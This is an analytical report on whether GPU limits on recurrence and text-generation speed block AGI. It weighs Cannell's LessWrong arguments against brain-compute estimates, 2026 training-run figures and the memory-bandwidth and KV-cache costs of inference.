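# Are hardware limits on recurrence and inference speed the main blockers to artificial general intelligence?

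## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work humans do. Nobody knows how much computation such a system needs, but the human brain is a rough guide. Jacob Cannell (2023) estimated in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a brain performs the equivalent of $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in its first 30 years. OpenAI kept the figure for its language model GPT-4 secret, but Cannell guessed that training it took about $10^{25}$, the top of that range. GPT-4 was not AGI, so if the amount of computation was about right, the model must have lacked something else.

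According to one argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have to wait for hardware that can handle two problems. Chips that train language models very quickly are much slower at inference, which means running a trained model to generate output. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, also lacks recurrence, the feedback loops found in a brain.

The puzzle exists only if GPT-4 fell short of AGI, which depends on what counts as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Gubrud had already used it. The term came with no agreed test. When GPT-4 appeared, Bubeck and colleagues argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that it showed a form of general intelligence, since it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall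 of G in AGI* (2026) counters with François Chollet's 2019 objection that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *A Definition of AGI*, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with adapted versions of the test batteries psychologists use on people. A score of 100% would be AGI, and neither GPT-4 nor its 2025 successor GPT-5 reached it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes models' failure on such tests to their uneven abilities. They are strong on knowledge but weak on some basic faculties, including long-term memory storage. Cannell used the term loosely. He called GPT-4 "proto-AGI" and wrote elsewhere of "the AGI we actually have", but he also said that such models were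 "not yet full AGI", and the remaining gap is what needs explaining.

### How a transformer reads and writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what each layer does.

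The stack has the same height however hard the question is. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, spells out the consequence: a single pass through the model cannot carry out any procedure that needs more and more steps as the problem grows. This is part of why GPT-3 failed when people asked it to divide large numbers in one go. Nor does the model carry a learned memory of its own internal state from one pass to the next. It has the text so far and nothing else. (Engineers do store intermediate results for earlier tokens, to save recomputing them, but a fresh reading of the same text would produce the same results.)

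Training and generation use this stack very differently. Suppose a model with 100 layers trains on an article of 1,000 tokens. The article already exists, so the model can predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all in the same pass. The training software then compares the predictions with the real text and works back down the stack to find out how to adjust the weights. Going up and back down takes about 200 layer-steps that must happen one after another, regardless of the article's length.

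Now suppose the model has to write the article. It cannot start on token 501 until it has chosen token 500. It therefore needs 1,000 passes in a row, or 100,000 layer-steps, each of which depends on the one before. Reading a user's prompt is like training in that all the tokens are available from the start.

The graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most of these models run on, suits training far better than generation. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, and it is most efficient when multiplying one large grid of numbers by another. Training provides large grids because it processes many tokens together. When the chip generates text one token at a time, it still has to fetch all the weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with each, so most of the units sit idle. Companies use this idle capacity by generating text for many users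 at once, which raises the total output but doesn't make any single user's text arrive sooner.

Recurrence is the remaining term. A recurrent network keeps a state, a summary of what it has seen so far, and updates it with every new input. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write this as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after it, and $f$ is the rule for updating, which the network learns. A bank account shows the difference. A recurrent network would carry the balance in its state and change it with each deposit or withdrawal. A transformer keeps the whole statement and works out the balance from the entries when it needs it. Brains are recurrent in this sense: the activity of the neurons at one moment feeds into their activity at the next.

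### The six premises

With these terms in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. The computation that goes into training the largest AI models has reached the range of a human lifetime, so a shortage of it no longer explains why they are not AGI.
2. GPUs speed up training on existing text, but they do not speed up the generation of new experience to anything like the same degree.
3. Transformers lack the recurrence of brains.
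4. The two limits are linked. A recurrent model must finish one state before it can compute the next, so it forfeits the all-at-once training that makes transformers practical.
5. These limits are the main obstacle to AGI.
6. Growing computing power will soon remove them.

The argument depends on premise 4 to explain why nobody has simply put recurrence back if it is so valuable (premise 3). Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind support premise 4. They argue that a model has to process its training text step by step if it is to track an arbitrary changing state indefinitely. They also think transformers suffer from lacking this ability, but they don't call it a barrier to AGI. The two complaints about hardware are then the same one, that GPUs are good at doing many things at once and bad at long chains of steps in which each step waits for the last. Generation is already such a chain, and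 recurrence would make training one too.

Recurrence therefore does not fix slow generation. In a 2024 forum comment, Cannell described transformers as "just as inefficient as RNNs" (recurrent neural networks) when they generate. A laboratory that switched to a fully recurrent model would still have slow generation and would add a second problem in training.

The list also omits the assumption that AGI has to learn a good deal from its own experience. Without that assumption, slow generation would not stand in the way of AGI. Cannell believed it, and wrote in the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that he expected AGI to learn continuously, so that "the training run doesn't really end". Someone who thinks that existing text is enough to reach AGI can accept premise 2 and still deny that slow generation is a blocker.

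Premise 5 also needs separate support, because it does not follow from the first four. A transformer may lack something that brains have and get by without it. It can write out its intermediate steps as text and read them back, which sends information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Mozer and colleagues accept that this makes transformers more powerful, but object that it is wasteful and that people do not need to talk themselves through every small inference. Premise 5 requires the lack to be close to disabling, which is a much stronger claim than that the workaround is wasteful.

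### What Cannell claimed

This report reconstructs the argument from two posts that Cannell, an engineer with a background in GPU programming, published on the forum LessWrong in April 2023, and from comments there. Cannell was responding to a different claim, the prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI somewhat smarter than people could rewrite itself into something overwhelmingly smarter, perhaps within days or hours. Cannell argued that intelligence requires computation and that the brain already uses its computation efficiently, which leaves little room for a sudden leap. But anyone who uses the brain as the standard must explain why a model with as much training as a brain does not match it, and Cannell gave more than one explanation.

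In the first post, Cannell estimates that a human lifetime involves $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ operations and about as many bytes of memory traffic. GPT-4's training fell orders of magnitude short of that memory traffic because GPUs can do arithmetic a hundred to a thousand times faster than they can move data. He called this "one likely reason" for the shortfall. This claim is about training, so it differs from premise 2, although both depend on the same feature of the chips.

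Cannell states premise 2 in the comments under the second post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He wrote that GPUs can speed up a model's learning from past knowledge, most of it human, but are not nearly as efficient at helping it gather its own experience faster. He called this "a major limitation". In a comment under the first post, he guessed that GPT-4 had taken in more than 100 human lifetimes of data in about three months, some 10,000 times faster than a person could. He wrote that this acceleration applied "only for training, not for inference" (inference means running a finished model).

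In the 2024 comment, Cannell connects this to the absence of AGI. He wrote that transformers are extremely efficient at absorbing book knowledge and inefficient at generating new experiences, and that this is "part of why we don't already have AGI". He thought that in practical work, language models at the time did well at tasks a knowledge worker could do without special preparation, but mostly could not compete with experts in jobs that require long training.

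The evidence that Cannell held premise 3 as a diagnosis is weaker. In the second post he does remark that transformers are "not even recurrent" and in that sense shallower than the brain. But he was replying to Yudkowsky, who had argued that a machine capable of a billion sequential operations per second could produce general intelligence more efficiently than a brain, whose neurons manage about a hundred. Cannell answered that physics favours parallel computation, and that the systems actually leading towards AGI were shallow and highly parallel. In that passage he uses the missing recurrence as evidence of how far a shallow design can go, which is nearly the opposite of explaining what GPT-4 lacked.

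*(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence* makes a claim even stronger than premise 5, since there might be a way around a main obstacle but not around a necessary condition. It argues that the usual way of training works only for tasks that break down into known intermediate steps, each simple enough for one pass through the model, and that more data, more chips and bigger models add nothing for any other task. This argument takes too little account of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own intermediate steps and the training software rewards it for a correct final answer, so nobody has to supply the steps in advance.

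Cannell did not attribute the lack of AGI entirely to hardware. In another forum exchange, he said he believed in "a software gap" between current AI systems and the brain's algorithms, which was part of the primary explanation for the lack of AGI and was closing. Recurrence is part of a model's design, but designers avoid it because of the hardware, so it could arguably count as either a software or a hardware problem. Still, Cannell wrote "part of why" about slow generation and accepted that there was a software gap, so he did not say that hardware limits are the main obstacle. The word "main" makes premise 5 stronger than anything in these posts and comments.

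Premise 6 can more fairly be attributed to Cannell. He predicted that AGI would need roughly GPT-4's level of training computation, and wrote in the second post that it was close but "will require a bit more compute and/or efficiency". But in the same post he says that chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturization, the process that has made chips faster for decades. If he was right about that, the extra computation would have to come largely from buying more chips or designing them differently, and the "efficiency" from better algorithms. Running more chips in parallel helps greatly with work that can be divided among them, but much less with steps that must run in order, which are the subject of premises 2 and 4.

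## Whether training compute already matches a human lifetime

Premise 1 depends on two numbers. One is the computation used to train a leading AI model, which companies mostly keep secret. The other is lifetime compute, the computation a brain performs from birth to about age 30, which nobody can measure directly. The usual unit for both is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication.

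### What a brain computes in 30 years

Cannell's estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* begins with synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. He puts their activity at about $10^{14}$ operations per second for the whole brain, where an operation is roughly one signal crossing one synapse. Thirty-two years is about $10^9$ seconds, so the lifetime total is

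$$10^{14} \times 10^{9} = 10^{23}$$

This is the low end of Cannell's range. The high end accounts for how inefficiently a GPU would do the same job. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and a brain does little work for a silent synapse, but a GPU multiplies entire matrices, including the zeros. Cannell suggests it would need perhaps $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, enough to update each of about $10^{14}$ synapses 100 times a second. Over a lifetime, that adds up to $10^{25}$ FLOP.

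He then raises both ends by a factor of ten, to between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, because a neural network has to train on real GPUs, which fetch data slowly. He guesses that GPT-4 took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, which is in the middle of that range.

Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* uses the same method with wider ranges for the inputs. According to Steven Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Carlsmith assumes $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each passing 0.1 to 1 signals per second. He counts 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, since a synapse may do more than one simple multiplication. Multiplying these gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, a 10,000-fold range.

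Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, favours the low end. He thinks $10^{14}$ synapses and one signal every ten seconds are the better guesses, and that 1 FLOP per signal is enough. He would also divide the result by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify the 100, but he illustrates the effect with a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs of the 1990s running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play the games, while a perfectly faithful imitation strained a 3-gigahertz PC. Byrnes settles on $10^{14}$ FLOP per second as "a very conservative upper bound". Over a lifetime that is $10^{23}$ FLOP, less than the roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

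Ajeya Cotra went the other way in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which used facts about biology to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. One of her anchors was the human lifetime. As Byrnes recounts in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), she took $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, roughly Carlsmith's median, and got $10^{24}$ FLOP over 30 years. She then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. Many models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and human technology tends to use much more energy than its natural counterparts.

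Byrnes calls the energy argument double counting. At the efficiency he assumes for existing chips, $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, against some 20 watts for a brain. The conversion from synapses to FLOP therefore already accounts for the computer's lower efficiency, and another factor of 1,000 would raise the power draw to 200 megawatts. His reply on data is weaker. He argues that a brain-like algorithm would learn from as little data as a brain does, which may be true but would not reduce the data a transformer needs.

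| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP over $10^9$ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | $10^{14}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Cannell, brain | $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ | $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ |
| Cannell, equivalent on GPUs | | $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ |
| Carlsmith, full range | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ |
| Cotra, median before adjustment | $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Cotra, after the factor of 1,000 | | $10^{27}$ |

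Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She doubted that people could design a network as efficient as a brain. Also, $10^{24}$ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and many companies could have afforded that or much more, yet none had produced transformative AI. She concluded that lifetime compute was probably a poor guide to how much compute AI needs. Cannell faced the same problem in 2023, but he still used lifetime compute as a guide and looked for what else AI was missing.

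### The largest training runs of 2026

GPT-4 is no longer a good test of the premise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its highest estimate, as charted by Our World in Data, is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is more than 90 times Cannell's figure for GPT-4, above every unadjusted range in the table, and almost equal to the $10^{27}$ that Cotra reached after multiplying by 1,000.

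Epoch has no figure for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic filled part of this gap in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used under $10^{26}$ FLOP, some considerably less. Public estimates had usually been too high, which is a reason to treat the GPT-6 Astra figure with some caution too. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about the announcement, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's biggest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models, and he supposed that one of them used about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

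Even a model trained with a little under $10^{26}$ FLOP would be near the top of Cannell's range for GPUs and far above Byrnes's bound. Only Cotra's adjusted figure is clearly higher. The training compute of the largest models has therefore reached the range of a human lifetime on nearly all of these estimates. The wide disagreement about the brain's compute matters less than it did in 2023, when a high estimate could have put GPT-4 well below a human lifetime's compute.

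Whether they have done so without becoming AGI is disputed. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra likely marks the start of AGI, which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition covers less than the full range of human cognitive work. But if OpenAI is right even by its own definition, GPT-4 may have fallen short partly because it needed much more compute, which would leave less for premises 2 and 3 to explain.

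### The second count: bytes moved

The hardware argument depends on GPT-4 having fallen short in some quantity, and Cannell proposed memory traffic. A synapse stores the strength of a connection and does the arithmetic with it. Each signal involves at least one read from memory, one multiplication and one write, so a brain performs about as many memory operations as arithmetic ones. Cannell counted each operation as roughly one byte, which gives $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ bytes over a lifetime.

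A GPU keeps most of its memory apart from its arithmetic units. The high-end chip in Cannell's estimate could perform $10^{15}$ FLOP per second but move only about $10^{12}$ bytes. At full speed, GPT-4's $10^{25}$ FLOP would take $10^{10}$ seconds of chip time, shared among thousands of chips. In that time their memories could deliver

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15}} \times 10^{12} = 10^{22}\ \text{bytes}$$

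GPT-4's training therefore moved between a thousandth and a tenth as many bytes as a brain moves in a lifetime. The chips' limited memory bandwidth causes this shortfall and also makes generation slow. Adding arithmetic units without improving the memory would not help with either problem.

Byrnes disputes that a mind needs so much traffic. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to about $10^{10}$ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which is about what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. A gaming GPU that moves $10^{12}$ bytes per second could read all of it 100 times a second. People also seem to use only a small part of their memory at once, since they sometimes need a reminder to recall things they know.

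Byrnes later weakened this argument. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after considering Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The GPU could still read that much ten times a second. He also accepted that a system needs far more capacity while learning than it needs to store what it has learned, perhaps because it has to keep track of many unlikely guesses in case one turns out to be right. This second correction weakens the argument more, because Cannell's count covers a lifetime of learning, while Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes describes an adult who has already learned.

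A computer may also not need to match the brain's memory traffic, because some of that traffic is probably repetition a computer can avoid. Byrnes notes that the visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which probably has to learn to detect edges separately. An image-recognition network can store one edge detector and apply it across the whole image. Similarly, a chip training a language model can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens.

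Even by Cannell's measure, the largest models have closed most of the gap with the brain. If the chips still did 1,000 FLOP for every byte they could move, a training run of $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would move about $10^{24}$ bytes, the middle of his range for the brain, and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would move $10^{23}$, the bottom of the range. A shortage of memory traffic is therefore a poor explanation for any limits of GPT-6 Astra, unless the true figure for the brain is close to $10^{25}$. Slow generation is a separate problem, because buying more chips does little to speed it up.

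### How many words a lifetime holds

A brain and a language model may use the same total computation but divide it among very different numbers of tokens. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that people think at about 10 tokens per second, based on a brain rhythm of about 100 cycles per second. Over a lifetime of 1 billion seconds, that makes 10 billion tokens. He guessed that GPT-4 trained on more than 100 lifetimes' worth of tokens, and perhaps 1,000, which would be 10 trillion tokens.

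Dividing compute by tokens shows the difference. GPT-4 would have spent about $10^{12}$ FLOP on each token of its training text. A brain spends $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ on each token of thought, so a person gets through far fewer words but puts 10 to 1,000 times as much computation into each. (Words are also only part of what a person learns from. Counting sights and sounds would shrink the gap in data, perhaps by a lot.)

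Cannell said that, for roughly the same compute, a laboratory could train either a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience or a model a hundredth of the size on far more, and he thought the results would differ. GPT-4 had much more knowledge than any one person, but it still seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Byrnes also notes that raising a child to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that puts the ratio of training to use at several hundred million. One explanation for the gap, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, is that a network as large as a brain should ideally train for millions of years, but people stop far sooner because they die. If so, lifetime compute is a poor guide to how much training intelligence requires.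 Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap, partly because people's skills tend to level off well before they die.

### Evolution and the algorithm

Lifetime compute also leaves out evolution. A baby's brain starts with a structure and a way of learning that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and a company that trains a model from random weights has to get these another way. If the human total should include the compute evolution used, no AI model's training compute has come close to it.

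Cannell replies that researchers have already repeated much of that search, and faster. He thinks evolution arrived at similar solutions in several separate lineages, and that AI researchers found the same ones when they developed neural networks. The size of the human genome gives him some support. Its roughly three billion letters amount to less than a gigabyte, far too little to record the strengths of $10^{14}$ synapses, so people must learn most of what they know after birth. But a gigabyte is enough room for a very good learning algorithm, and that may be what AI models lack. Byrnes believes a small team could work out the innate part by trial and error, although he expects the brain's way of learning to be quite unlike a transformer's.

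Cannell accepts that compute alone doesn't guarantee AGI, because the algorithm determines whether $10^{25}$ FLOP "results in an AGI or a weather simulation or noise". He uses lifetime compute only to indicate how much a successful training run should take. One commenter objected that Einstein was vastly more productive as a scientist than an average person, without using any more FLOP. Cannell answered that science is often a winner-take-all race, so fame exaggerates differences in ability. His answer weakens the Einstein example, but people with similar brains and equally long lives still differ in what they can do.

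The Claude models are better evidence on this point, because they show how much more capability the same amount of compute can produce as methods improve. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI capabilities with under $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, at most about a ninth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4's $10^{25}$ FLOP, used with the methods of its time, would therefore have produced less capability than the same amount would now. GPT-4 could have matched a brain in raw operations and still used them poorly, and recurrence is only one of many changes that might have helped.

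## Why GPUs speed up training more than text generation

Premise 2 depends on how many tokens a GPU can process each time it fetches a weight from memory. In training, it processes thousands of tokens per fetch. In generation, it processes only one token per fetch for each conversation or task it is running.

### Keeping the arithmetic units busy

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves between memory and the arithmetic units. The matching ratio for a chip is its top arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move per second. If a program's intensity is below the chip's ratio, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic would not help. Text generation can have an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte or less, according to Gschwind, in *AI*, a 2025 article on inference.

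How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows where such a low number comes from. Suppose a layer's weights form a grid with $D$ rows and $F$ columns, and $B$ tokens pass through it together. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes $2BDF$ FLOP. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the chip moves $2DF$ bytes of weights, $2BD$ bytes of input and $2BF$ bytes of output. In a large model, $D$ and $F$ are above 10,000 while $B$ is at most a few hundred in generation, so the weights account for nearly all the traffic:

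$$\frac{2BDF}{2BD + 2DF + 2BF} \approx \frac{2BDF}{2DF} = B$$

The arithmetic intensity is therefore roughly the number of tokens that share each fetch.

How many tokens a chip needs depends on its specifications. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) calls NVIDIA's H100 the chip most used for inference. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second for it, but NVIDIA (2024) notes on the datasheet that this assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip weights that are zero. Without it, the speed is half as high, about 990 trillion. The NVIDIA figure for memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so

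$$\frac{990 \times 10^{12}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 295$$

In training, a single 1,000-token article would be enough to keep the chip busy, and training software processes many articles at once. Most prompts are also long enough to keep the chip busy during prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. But when generating text, each copy of the model processes only one token at a time, so about 295 copies would have to generate at once to keep the chip busy.

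Storing the weights in 8 bits does not change this number. The H100's ratio doubles to 590 FLOP per byte, according to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), but each copy also does twice as much arithmetic per byte, because each byte now holds a whole weight instead of half of one.

For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, an H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With a single copy running, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Running 295 copies that share each read of the weights would yield 295 tokens in the same 21 milliseconds, if the chip had enough memory for all the copies.

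NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip has a ratio of only 208 FLOP per byte for 16-bit arithmetic, based on NVIDIA's figures of 4,000 trillion FLOP and 19.2 trillion bytes per second. But it is much faster at 8-bit arithmetic, where it needs about 456 copies. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA doubled the width of the arithmetic units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers because it expects most AI work to move to them. For that work, the imbalance is greater on Rubin than on the H100.

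Providers can use smaller batches (fewer requests processed at once), which speeds up each step but raises the cost per token. In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentioned coding services that charge six times the normal price to generate text 2.5 times as fast. His guest Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, attributed this mainly to batch size. Pope said that generating without batching could cost a thousand times as much per token.

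### The cost that batching cannot spread

Batching works because all the copies use the same weights, but each copy has its own text. For every token in that text, the copy stores keys and values in each attention layer. The keys help determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the values hold the information it can contribute to them. These stored keys and values, called the KV cache, save the model from processing the whole text again for each new token, but in an ordinary transformer the chip has to read the entire cache every time.

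How To Scale Your Model calculates the arithmetic intensity of this step as

$$\frac{ST}{S+T}$$

where $S$ is the number of tokens in the cache and $T$ is the number of new tokens a copy processes together. In prefill, all the tokens are new, so $S = T$ and the intensity is $T/2$. A prompt of 600 tokens would therefore have an intensity of 300, enough for an H100. In generation, $T = 1$, and the intensity stays at about 1 however long the text is. The number of copies does not appear in the formula, because twice as many copies bring twice as much cache to read.

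The textbook works this out for LLaMA 2 13B, a 13-billion-weight model from 2023. Its weights take up 26 GB, and the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 GB, so the caches for four copies take up more memory than the weights. On eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, one copy could generate at most about 200 tokens per second. With 240 copies, the total would rise to only 964, or about 4 per second for each copy, and the eight chips don't have enough memory for many more than 16 copies.

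### Cannell's thousand copies

Cannell's 2024 comment on slow generation was about this cache. He was replying to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), which argued that the computers used to train an AGI could run more than a million copies of it. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 H100s. If each H100 could generate 2,000 tokens per second and each copy needed 40 tokens per second, the same chips could run 1.2 million copies. Cannell agreed with the general point but objected that the chips would run out of memory long before they ran out of arithmetic capacity.

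He imagined a model with 1 TB (a trillion bytes) of weights and 1 TB of cache per copy. Training it could keep the chips almost fully busy. An H100 could do up to 1,000 FLOP in the time it took to move one byte, so, he wrote, generation would need about 1,000 copies running in parallel to keep the chips as busy. The caches alone would take up 1,000 TB.

Cannell's ratio of 1,000 is too high for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. It is close to the ratio for NVIDIA's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity, about 1,180 FLOP per byte. By his reasoning, the ordinary 16-bit ratio of 295 would require 295 copies and 295 TB of cache.

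But his example also understates the problem, since it includes the memory needed to store the caches but not the time needed to read them. A single copy has to read 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of cache for every token. A thousand copies sharing the weights read 1,001 TB to produce 1,000 tokens, so the memory traffic per token only halves, to about 1 TB. The arithmetic intensity rises from about 1 to about 2, and the H100 would still be using less than 1% of its arithmetic speed.

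In this example, cost would be a bigger difficulty than speed. Holding the weights and caches would take about 12,500 H100s, or 12.5 per copy. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that each chip can read its whole memory in 24 milliseconds. Every copy could therefore, in theory, generate about 42 tokens per second, between four and five times Cannell's estimate of how fast people think. At $2 per chip per hour, a round figure Pope uses for rental, each copy would cost $25 an hour, about as much as many human workers.

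### What prices suggest about the gap

Another commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* thought Cannell was exaggerating. The commenter wrote that, in practice, chips generate tokens only 3 to 10 times less efficiently than they process prompt tokens, and that prices reflected this. OpenAI charged three times as much for generated tokens as for prompt tokens, and Anthropic charged five times as much. The commenter did not expect the efficiency gap to change much with larger models.

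Cannell answered that a price is an average over very different requests. A factual question to a chatbot needs hardly any cache. If all requests were like that, providers could run batches of more than 1,000, and generated tokens would cost no more than prompt tokens. If every request instead used the longest text the model accepts, and one copy's cache took up 10% of the memory, only about ten copies would fit. With a ratio of 1,000, the chip would then run at 1% of its top speed. If prefill runs at 30% of top speed, generated tokens should cost 30 times as much as prompt tokens.

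With the ordinary ratio of 295, this formula gives 3.4% instead of 1%, but it again leaves out the time spent reading the caches. Suppose the weights fill half the memory and the caches of five copies fill the rest. In each step, the chip performs about five FLOP for every byte of weights, one per copy, and one FLOP for every byte of cache. The average is three FLOP per byte, and 3 divided by 295 is 1%. Cannell's two errors cancel out in this case, so his estimate is about right.

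Prices have changed little since the commenter checked them. In April 2026, Pope recalled that generated tokens cost three to five times as much as prompt tokens. Cannell had argued that providers did not charge their true costs, but Pope pointed out that providers have a reason to keep prices close to costs, since competitors could otherwise undercut them. Patel and Pope concluded from the price ratio that memory bandwidth still limits generation by a large margin.

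Google's pricing also shows some sign of the effect of long texts that Cannell described. Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens, though this is still far from a factor of 30. Pope suggested that reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at around that length.

Cannell also made an argument about the cost of agents that work in many small steps. With GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, reading a history of 128,000 tokens cost about $1.25, and writing 1,000 new ones cost $0.03. If an agent reread its whole history at each step, each step would cost more than the last, and the total cost would grow with the square of the time it worked. Providers have since made this cheaper by storing the cache between requests. Patel put the price of stored tokens at about a tenth of the usual price, which would reduce the $1.25 to about 13 cents.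 The cost of each step would still rise with the length of the history.

### How engineers have narrowed the gap

Smaller caches have done the most to speed up the part of text generation that batching cannot. Attention works through many parallel units called heads. In LLaMA 2 13B, each head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, which shrinks the cache. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a cache five times smaller would raise LLaMA 2 13B's total speed with 240 copies from 964 to 4,529 tokens per second. Models seem to lose little quality from sharing keys and values, and Meta adopted grouped-query attention in Llama 3. Llama 3 70B's cache takes 328 kB per token, based on the dimensions listed in How To Scale Your Model. That is less than half as much as in the much smaller LLaMA 2 13B.

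Multi-head latent attention instead compresses the keys and values into a shorter list of numbers. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses this method. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the model's cache for 8,000 tokens at about 280 MB, compared with 500 GB for its weights. The compression makes attention need about four times as much arithmetic, but this is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

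| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 819 kB | 82 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 328 kB | 33 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 kB | 3.5 GB |
| Gemini 3.1 (Pope's estimate) | 1.7 kB | 0.17 GB |

The Gemini figure is much less certain than the others. Pope worked backwards from the 200,000-token price threshold and guessed that the model uses 100 billion weights per token. He called the result plausible, "if maybe a little bit small".

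Other methods avoid reading the whole cache. Local attention limits how far back some layers look. Sparse attention selects a small part of the history for each new token. Pope said that some of DeepSeek's published designs make the work of reading the cache grow with roughly the square root of the text's length, so a text 100 times longer would take only about ten times as much work. He warned that quality suffers if a model looks at too few tokens. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token, much like the state of a recurrent network.

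Quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits, reduces the traffic from both weights and caches. Gschwind describes a method that reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits each with very little loss of accuracy. The 500 GB figure for Kimi is based on 4 bits per weight. At 16 bits, its weights would take 2 TB.

Mixture of experts makes tokens cheaper but widens the gap between training and generation for anyone without thousands of simultaneous users. A model of this type divides most of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token, which saves arithmetic in both training and generation. However, different copies use different experts, so a chip serving a large batch still has to read nearly all the weights. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the batch must grow by the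 ratio of total weights to weights used, which is about 19 for DeepSeek V3. With a chip ratio of 300, that means about 5,700 copies. (Pope used a ratio of 8 for the same model and arrived at 2,400.) The largest providers have enough users to fill batches of this size.

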